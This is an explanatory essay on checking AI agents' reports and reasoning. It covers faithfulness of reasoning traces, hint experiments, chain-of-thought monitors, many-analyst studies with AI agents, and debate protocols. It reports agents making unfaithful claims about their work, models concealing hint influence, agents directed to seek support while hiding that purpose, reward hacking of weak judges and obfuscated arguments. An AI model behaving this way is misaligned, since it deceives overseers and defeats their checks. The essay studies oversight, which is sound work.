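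They also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It uses GPT-6 Astra, guided by the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. The researchers scored both versions against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector.

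### What caused the fault

The developer can test the agent's change by restoring the old display function. If the wrong date returns, and disappears again with the new version, the change removes the symptom, but this doesn't prove that the old function caused the fault. Another function may have saved the wrong date, and the agent may have made the display function add a day. The screen would now be right, but confirmation emails that use the saved date would still be wrong. The developer can distinguish these two cases by checking the saved date before the display function receives it.

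Agents often skip this kind of experiment. Of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 25 presented a cause as settled without observations that isolated it. In one case, an audio program played no sound, and the agent blamed a single component, although another AI assessment had only suggested that this component might be responsible. The sound later returned when the program bypassed a larger part of the processing chain, but the faulty component couldn't be identified from this fix because it bypassed several components at once.

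*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured how often successful actions and correct explanations occur together. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main model, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten consecutive rounds, the model looked at measurements, named a likely cause, chose a change and then saw the result.

In one task, the model tried to make small programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, which translates code into a form the processor can run. It had only indirect measurements of the processor's activity. In the other, it tuned a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes to the training settings, and had direct measurements of the classifier's errors and the stability of its training. An action succeeded if it improved the result, and an explanation succeeded if the measurements changed as the model's hypothesis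 implied.

| Measure | Compiler | Training settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful actions | 72% | 60% |
| Successful explanations | 41% | 90% |

If both percentages cover the same attempts, at least 31% of the compiler attempts had a successful action but a failed explanation, and at least 30% of the tuning attempts had a successful explanation but a failed action.

On one compiler benchmark, the model predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the tuning task, the model correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had made training unstable. It then limited the size of each training update, but the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

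Chacón Sartori suggests that general rules learned in training can help a model choose good actions when the cause is hard to observe, while good measurements help with diagnosis but don't identify the best remedy. The experiments can't establish this, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty, number of options and how much reliable advice exists about them. The score for explanations is also imperfect, because a measurement can change as predicted but for an unrelated reason, and a correct explanation can fail if the instruments are too coarse to detect the effect.

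The study shows that an action can succeed when the explanation for it is wrong and fail when the explanation is right, but it covers only two tasks and doesn't show how often either happens in ordinary programming. For the booking website, a working repair therefore doesn't confirm the agent's diagnosis, and the repair could fail even if the diagnosis is correct.

### Why the agent chose the change

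Suppose the ticket that reported the wrong dates also said, "I think it's the display function." The agent may have followed this suggestion and written the supporting analysis afterward. Experiments on the website can't reveal this, because if the suggestion was right, they would support the analysis however the agent reached its conclusion. Schlick thought people could not be mistaken about their present experience, but nobody has a comparable reason to trust a model's statements about the computation behind its answer.

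Researchers test such statements by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. The best-known experiments are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the model's answer in those experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

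Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints all pointed to wrong answers, and included an opinion from a Stanford professor and a supposed answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies. The definition alone can change the rate substantially. For hints that cited an expert or similar authority, an AI judge found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" found one in 97.3%. Such a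 phrase can appear in a trace without any indication that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its final answers.

A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a change of answer after a hint may be a coincidence. Young reduced this problem with settings that limit random variation, but ran each version of a question only once.

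The developer of the booking website could run the agent 20 times with the suggestion in the ticket and 20 times without it. If the agent changed the display function in 18 of the runs with the suggestion and 5 of the runs without it, the suggestion clearly influences its choice, whatever reason it gives in its report. But because the agent sometimes chooses that function without the suggestion, the developer can't tell from this experiment whether the suggestion was decisive in the original run.

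An agent gets much of its information from files, emails and web pages, and newer experiments suggest that traces are less informative about those influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models received information about the user's views, then answered contested questions, such as how a county should vote on resettling refugees. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

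When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the views. In another test, the researchers told the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning. They used a different measure here, the share of all answers that matched the user's views without a recorded decision. The warning changed the difference between the user's message and a tool on that measure by at most 7 points for any model.

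Some of the records may be missing because the user's views didn't affect the answer. Each question appeared with both possible preferences, so a model that took the same side regardless of the user's views would match them half the time. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without the information, but some of the remaining matches could still be coincidences.

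### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful even if it isn't a true account of what caused the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations help to predict what they will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another model then predicts how the first will judge a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

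gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

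The study calls an explanation faithful to the extent that it helps people predict the model's behavior. Many other researchers use the word for an explanation that reflects the actual process behind an answer, which is a stronger requirement. An explanation can help with prediction without meeting it. For example, the agent's explanation might help the developer predict which function it will change next time, even if the agent always picks the function that the ticket mentions and then finds a technical reason.

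Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making the predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, contrary to that principle, so the men died in both versions.

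### Detecting a behaviour without knowing its cause

An overseer may want to know whether a trace reflects the computation behind an answer (faithfulness), or only whether a monitor can use it to detect bad behaviour (monitorability). Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one does not establish the other, and give two case studies.

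In the first, open-weight models looked for security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the answer and a reference answer. For the main model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human label on 42% of analyses, whereas always choosing the most common label would have matched it on 53%. Across three open-weight models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

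One of these analyses claimed that a hidden character in the middle of a text would make the program reserve too little memory for a copy. This is wrong because the character marks the end of a text, so the functions that measure and copy the text both stop there, and the reserved memory is sufficient. Like the cosine rule, the claim can be checked with a few facts, in this case about the two functions, but all three jurors accepted it.

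Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the traces reflected the models' internal computation. They suppressed a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-14B associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. They conclude that a monitor's failure is not enough to show that a trace is unfaithful. That conclusion is sound, because the jury had everything it needed to judge the analysis without knowing how the model had produced it. But the study is a weaker example of a faithful trace that a monitor can't use, because the effect on verdicts was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

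The second study used hints that an expert favoured a wrong answer. In all 22 test cases, a GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer. However, the monitor had access to the correct answers, and a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't establish that the trace helped.

The researchers then tried seven times to find a small part of the model that carried the hint's effect, and failed each time. The effect may be spread across the model, or their methods may have missed the part that carries it. About 73% of the traces mentioned the hint, but without knowing how the hint worked, the researchers couldn't tell whether those mentions described its influence accurately. Checking that a trace agrees with the answer wouldn't settle this either, since the chess models gave win rates that were consistent but inaccurate.

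Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing reasoning should specify which property it concerns, what material the monitor saw, and which links between the model, the trace, the answer and the monitor have been tested. They expect newer models to be better monitors than their jury. But once a monitor is better than human experts, agreement with those experts can no longer show that its judgements are correct, so evaluators will need other evidence, such as the result of running the code.

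### Access to the full trace

What an overseer can learn from a trace also depends on how much of it the developer releases. People who run open-weight models can read the full trace, as Young and Gema and colleagues did. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the documentation of the main commercial providers:

| Developer | What customers can see |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The full trace, a summary or no text, depending on the display setting |
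| OpenAI | Summaries only |
| Google | The full trace in its web console, but only a cryptographic signature when a program calls the model |

This is one researcher's reading of the documents in September 2026, and developers can change these policies at any time.

Li and colleagues warn that a summary of a model's reasoning may leave out doubts and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the booking agent's trace contains "The ticket blames the display function, so I'll start there," a summary might reduce this to "Identified the display function as the source of the fault." The developer would lose the only written sign that the agent had followed the suggestion in the ticket.

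## Many AI analysts working on one dataset

Anyone with the data and the code can rerun a data analysis, so it looks easier to check than an agent's account of its own reasons. But rerunning the code repeats the analyst's decisions about which cases to leave out, how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for, without testing them.

### Twenty-nine teams and one football question

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues measured how much such decisions matter when people make them. They gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The records covered 146,028 player-referee pairs, with 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain.

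Each result was an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant excess of red cards for dark-skinned players, and nine did not. The extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Still, someone who read only one report, picked at random, would have had about a three in ten chance of reading one that found no significant effect.

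The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods did not readily explain the spread in results. One dispute was about whether to adjust for a player's club and league. The records listed only his club and league when the data were collected, but the red cards came from his whole career. A team leader found that adjusting for these variables might explain some of the non-significant results, so the organisers asked the ten teams that had done so to rerun their analyses without them. By then the teams had seen everybody's results, so they could no longer decide blind.

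The question was also ambiguous. It could mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, which a simple comparison shows, or whether referees treat them differently for the same behaviour, which requires adjusting for things like playing position. Teams that read the question differently could disagree without any of them being wrong.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents and removed that ambiguity by specifying which quantity to estimate. They used the football records, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and data from American election surveys. The agents ran on four models from the Claude 4.5 and Qwen3 families. An AI auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them (67%).

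The analyses that passed still disagreed. The survey question was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely, and the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which regression method they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they combined survey years.

The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false, some that it was probably true, and some to search for the analysis that best supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

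The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents had to search for support, compared with less than a quarter of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The most insistent instructions also barred agents from mentioning the purpose of the exercise in their reports, so someone reading only the report would not have known that purpose. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the data and code.

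Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found similar disagreement among 150 agents running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American share fund between 2015 and 2024. When testing whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume also depends on the share price. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents' answers.

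After the agents reviewed each other's work in writing, 42% of them changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. The researchers then showed them the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had used dollar volume, 87% switched to share volume, while 68% of those that had used share volume switched to dollar volume. Gao and Xiao attribute the switching to imitation, so agreement among agents that have read each other's reports is weak evidence that they are right.

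Agents can also agree because they tend to choose the same methods. When the researchers gave the task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 chose share volume as their measure. The range covering the middle half of the estimates shrank from 10.7 percentage points to 1.7. An overseer who had used only Codex would have seen near agreement and might not have learned how much the choice of measure mattered.

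### Two choices that reverse a result

Suppose an agent analyses school records to see whether mathematics tutoring helps pupils pass an exam. It compares 2,000 pupils who signed up for tutoring with 2,000 who did not. Of those who signed up, 500 left early. All the pupils took a mid-year test two months after the tutoring began.

| Pupils | Upper half on mid-year test | Lower half | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
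| Did not sign up | 640 of 800 passed (80%) | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 1,120 of 2,000 (56%) |
| Signed up | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 1,180 of 2,000 (59%) |
| Signed up and finished | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 1,060 of 1,500 (70.7%) |

The agent has to decide whether to leave out the early leavers and whether to adjust for the mid-year test by comparing pupils in the same half. Its choices determine the apparent effect of tutoring on the pass rate:

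| Early leavers | No adjustment | Adjusted for the mid-year test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | +14.7 points | +4 points |
| Kept | +3 points | −5 points |

Each option is defensible. An analyst might leave out pupils who left early because they received little tutoring, or keep them because they may have left when the tutoring wasn't helping. Adjusting for the test makes sense if stronger pupils were more likely to sign up, but if tutoring raised the test marks, comparing pupils with similar marks hides part of its benefit.

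One agent could therefore report that tutoring raised the pass rate by almost 15 points, and another that it lowered it by 5 points. A checker who recalculates every percentage will approve both reports. A wrong percentage could undermine either conclusion, but correct percentages give the checker no reason to prefer either report.

A more exact question would settle one of the choices. If the school wants to know whether to offer tutoring, it has to allow for pupils who will leave early, so the analysis should keep them. The answer is then +3 or −5, depending on the adjustment.

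Published research has the same problem. Gao and Xiao had agents reproduce the main estimates of ten papers from a leading management journal, and they succeeded for all ten. The agents then tried other analyses that a separate agent had rated as valid. Depending on the paper, between 0% and 78% of these analyses kept the direction and statistical significance of the published result. One paper's conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the figures don't show how common such sensitivity is.

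### Which assumption to blame

Someone who is convinced that tutoring works can blame the adjustment for the result of −5. The difficulty of ruling out such a reply is called the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and Quine, who held that most sentences can be tested against experience only in groups. Even if tutoring works, we can expect tutored pupils in each half to do better only if they are otherwise like the untutored pupils, the exam tests what the tutors taught, and the records are accurate.

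If a theory T and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a prediction that fails, then at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but the failure does not show which one.

In an example from physics, Albert Michelson looked for signs that the earth was moving through the ether and found none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, defenders of the ether then blamed the assumption that the arms of his apparatus kept their length. They proposed that objects contract as they move through the ether, by just enough to cancel the expected effect. Edward Morley and Dayton Miller later set out to test this hypothesis separately.

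Probabilities show how two people can reasonably blame different assumptions. Suppose an analyst gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and a single assumption A a probability of 0.6, treats them as independent, and expects the prediction to succeed only if both are true. When the prediction fails,

P(T | failure) = P(T and not A) / P(failure) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78

The probability of A falls much further, from 0.6 to 0.13. A colleague who started with the two probabilities swapped would end up giving the theory 0.13. Both reasoned correctly from the same failed prediction, so checking the prediction again would not resolve their disagreement. They need a separate test of the assumption. Writing out the assumptions, as in winding back, at least shows them what they could test.

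### What counts as a harm

Some choices depend on values as well as facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kristen Intemann's example of births to low-risk parents in the United States. Studies that find home births less safe than hospital births typically count deaths of infants and parents, which are rare in both settings. They leave out caesareans and episiotomies (surgical cuts to widen the birth opening), which are relatively common in hospitals. Whether analysts count these as harms can therefore affect which option looks safer.

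Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 planned home births lead to 10 deaths and 500 caesareans, and 10,000 hospital births lead to 5 deaths and 2,000 caesareans. If one death counts as much as w caesareans, the total harm is

home: 10w + 500

hospital: 5w + 2,000

The totals are equal when w is 300. Hospital births look safer if a death counts for more than 300 caesareans, and home births look safer if it counts for less. We can calculate the 300 from the birth records, but they don't determine how much a death should count. An overseer can check whether a report states which harms it includes and how it weighs them, but cannot use facts to check whether the weights are right.

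Values can also affect the data before the statistical analysis begins. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, from the philosopher Heather Douglas, researchers studying whether dioxins cause tumours in rats have to classify borderline samples of liver tissue. Counting doubtful cases as malignant risks excessive regulation of industry, while counting them as benign risks leaving the public exposed to a dangerous chemical. Two careful researchers who weigh these risks differently could therefore produce different tumour counts from the same slides.

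### Five strategies from black-hole astronomy

Physicists often have to use general relativity to interpret observations of black holes, even when they want to test that theory. *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2025) identifies five strategies for reducing the risk that the theory determines the result. The tutoring analysis has a similar problem, because its result depends on an assumption about the mid-year test.

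Independent evidence comes from studying the same thing in another way. Astronomers can estimate the mass of the black hole in the galaxy M87 both from its image and from the motions of nearby stars and gas. The school could look for a similar tutoring scheme elsewhere that had too many applicants and allocated places by lottery. Because chance decided who received tutoring there, the analysis would not need to adjust for the mid-year test. A benefit there would be good evidence for tutoring in general, but this school's pupils or tutors might be different. Asking another AI agent to analyse the original records would not help in the same way, because those records would still not show who was ahead before tutoring began.

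Weakening means varying the assumptions and widening the stated uncertainty to cover the results. The team that produced the M87 image used several methods and blurred the images to match the least sharp one. The school's agent could report an effect somewhere between −5 and +15 points. That would be honest, but the school couldn't use it to decide whether to keep paying for tutoring. Doboszewski and Elder likewise reject weakening for estimates of the properties of colliding black holes, because it would make the results uninformative.

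Comparing explicit alternatives is more informative. Astronomers have calculated what they would expect to observe if the object in M87 were a wormhole or some other exotic body, and compared this with the data. In the tutoring example, the mid-year marks could be explained by stronger pupils signing up or by tutoring raising the marks. Under the first explanation, the tutored pupils should already have been ahead the previous year, and under the second they should not, so the school can look up that year's marks. But the true explanation may be one that nobody has considered. For example, the tutored pupils might have had the same earlier marks as the others but signed up because they had just become more determined to pass.

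Researchers can also look for an effect that many alternative explanations would produce. Black holes have no surface. If one of two colliding objects did have a surface, the gravitational waves might include echoes, whatever the object was made of. Searches have not found any echoes so far. In the school, if the pupils who signed up were more able or more determined, they would probably also do better in geography, which nobody tutored. A large advantage in geography would suggest that the groups differed from the start, but it would not show how. Finding no advantage would be less informative, because some pupils may be determined only in mathematics.

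A check of this kind exposed a problem in one of the papers that Gao and Xiao examined. The paper's conclusion held in 91 of 192 analyses, but only one of those 91 also passed a placebo check, which looks for an apparent effect before a real one was possible.

The last strategy is to add parameters that represent possible departures from an assumption. To test general relativity, physicists add terms to their model of a gravitational wave that would be zero if the theory were exactly right, then check whether the data favour other values. This doesn't require a complete rival theory.

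For the tutoring, let k be the share of the tutored pupils' mid-year advantage that existed before tutoring began. Of the pupils who signed up, 60% were in the upper half on the test, compared with 40% of the others. Pupils in the upper half passed 40 percentage points more often, so the advantage is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. If the analysis keeps the early leavers, the effect of tutoring in percentage points is

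effect = 3 − 8k

The effect is +3 if none of the advantage existed beforehand and −5 if all of it did, and it changes sign at k = 3/8. The two sides can now argue about whether more than three-eighths of the advantage existed beforehand, and the previous year's marks could help them estimate that share. The formula still assumes that any earlier difference between the groups shows up in the mid-year test.

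None of these strategies can determine how many caesareans should count as equal to one death. Adding w as a parameter shows the values at which the ranking changes, but people still have to choose w.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means filing a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. If the school's agent had done this, it could not have tried all four analyses and reported only the one that gave almost 15 points. But the plan might still have specified the wrong adjustment. If tutoring raised the mid-year marks, adjusting for them hides some of the benefit of tutoring, even if the agent planned the adjustment in advance.

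An agent can run the four analyses in minutes, choose one, and then write a plan that specifies it. The overseer should therefore release the exam results only after the agent has deposited its plan, and should log every run, including those by other agents working on the same question. Otherwise somebody could register 20 agents with different plans and publish only the most favourable result.

Gao and Xiao used a partial version of this safeguard when they examined the ten papers. One agent specified how to judge statistical significance before any other agent estimated the alternatives.

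### Running every reasonable analysis

Another remedy, called multiverse analysis, is to run all the reasonable analyses and publish the whole set. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the possible choices, a second rates them, a third runs the combinations that remain, and a fourth reviews the code. The median cost was $56 a paper. By comparison, 343 researchers spent an estimated 27 years of combined work on the human study that Gao and Xiao used as the model for their experiment with 150 agents.

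The share of analyses that favour tutoring depends partly on how many near-duplicates the agent runs, so it can't be read as the probability that tutoring works. Three of the four tutoring analyses, or 75%, favour tutoring. Suppose the agent also adjusts for the mid-year test by dividing pupils into quarters and into tenths, and the direction of each result stays the same. Five of the eight analyses now favour tutoring, and the share has fallen to 62.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about tutoring. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their own percentages count near-duplicates separately.

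The list may also omit an important choice. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues compared agents' analyses with a fixed list of choices and found that about a third of 1,120 recorded items were not on it. In one case, an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. AI agents may all miss the same option, too. None of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this.

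Somebody also has to decide which analyses are reasonable. For the ten papers, an agent did this, rating 952 choices valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three papers, it rejected a choice behind the published headline result. The original researchers might disagree, and rerunning the code would not show who is right. But the system records a reason for each rejection, so an expert can dispute it.

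A multiverse analysis is more useful for finding which choices matter. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the 29 football teams and let them decide anything it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the unwritten choices mattered little for that method. In the tutoring example, once the school has decided to keep the early leavers, adjusting for the mid-year test determines whether tutoring appears to help or harm. An overseer with time for one more check should therefore ask for the previous year's marks before recalculating the percentages.

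## Long arguments in which no single step looks wrong

In the tutoring example, the school knew which fact would help most, the previous year's marks. In a long argument, an overseer may not know what to look up. Suppose an AI model gives a 200-step argument that a chemical plant is safe to restart. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is wrong. An overseer who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of including the faulty one. To raise the chance to 95%, the overseer has to check 190. The overseer must also recognise the faulty step on reading it, and AI checkers often fail to find the first error in much shorter mathematical solutions.

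### Two debaters and one disputed step

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a method for finding the faulty step faster. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The opposing debater is rewarded for winning, so it has an incentive to search for the fault and direct the judge to it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation line by line, and the second disputes a single line, which calls a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge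 can look up the version without having to read the rest of the code, trust either AI, or decide whether the change works.

In the 200-step argument, the opponent could say which half contains the fault, then which half of that half, and so on. Eight rounds would be enough to reach a single step, because 2⁸ is 256. The judge would then have to settle only that step, but the opponent has to know where the fault is.

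### What judges do with a debate

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether short debates help the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

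A judge can also reach the right verdict by copying the better debater. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports on debates about code, logic and mathematics in which a critic could accept or reject a proposed answer. Debate helped mainly when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gap is partly because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. Letting the debaters reply to each other made almost no difference. A judge who follows the critic is relying on a model's claim, so the disputed step is no longer an independent checkpoint.

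Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The judge ruled on the final answer and usually saw a single critique, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters can trace a fault through a long argument.

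### Faults that neither debater can find

A better judge would not help if the honest debater couldn't find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in debates between people about physics questions. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. In each round, the debaters broke an answer into smaller claims, and the debate continued on one of them.

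A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge hears much the same exchange in both cases. As in the Duhem–Quine problem, someone can know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

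Factoring gives a simple illustration. Suppose somebody claims that 8,633 is prime and supports this with two subclaims:

1. It has no factor from 2 to 46.
2. It has no factor from 47 to 92.

The search can stop there because any number of this size that isn't prime has a factor below 93. The second subclaim is false, since 8,633 = 89 × 97. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime without revealing a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. Both debaters would then know that one of the subclaims was false, but not which one.

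Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the conclusion were true, but is otherwise as likely to be true as false. The argument consists of the subclaim and the statement "if the subclaim is true, so is the conclusion". If the conclusion is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. The debater then splits both claims in the same way. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, each with about a 0.4% chance of being the false one.

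The researchers thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. This evidence consists of worked examples rather than a measured failure rate, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults.

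An expert's knowledge may not help with checking an argument, because it can take a different form. A physicist may recognise the right answer from having solved many similar problems, while the only argument a layperson can follow is long and unfamiliar to the physicist. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related point that AI's advantage probably lies more in learning facts about the world that people haven't learned than in computing power, which is the advantage theories of debate usually assume. It argues that theories of oversight should therefore focus on learning.

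### How small risks add up

If nobody can identify the faulty step, an overseer might try to estimate the risk in the whole argument from the risk in each step. The chance that at least one step is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. For 200 steps that each have a 0.005 chance of being wrong,

P(at least one step is wrong) ≤ 200 × 0.005 = 1

This bound guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. To keep the summed risk of 200 steps below 5%, the risk per step has to be below 0.05/200 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. To confirm such a low error rate with 95% confidence, the overseer would need to test about 12,000 similar steps and find no errors.

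The true risk depends on how the errors are related:

| If each of 200 steps has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and | Chance that at least one is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| all the errors occur together | 0.5% |
| the errors are independent | 63% |
| no two errors ever occur together | 100% |

An obfuscated argument is like the last row, because exactly one step is false and suspicion is spread evenly over all of them. A reviewer who estimates the risk in each step can't distinguish it from an argument that is almost certainly sound. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because a program checks every step, with an error rate so low that even thousands of steps add little risk.

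### Rewarding an opponent for honest uncertainty

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 so that the honest side could win without locating the fault. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
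2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it moved the other way, the prover loses points.
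5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat the process from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the lowest level, a human judge settles the claim, and the verdict takes the place of the new probability.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. On average, the prover's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

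where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weights grow from round to round, so the human verdict counts most. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator considers its answer likely.

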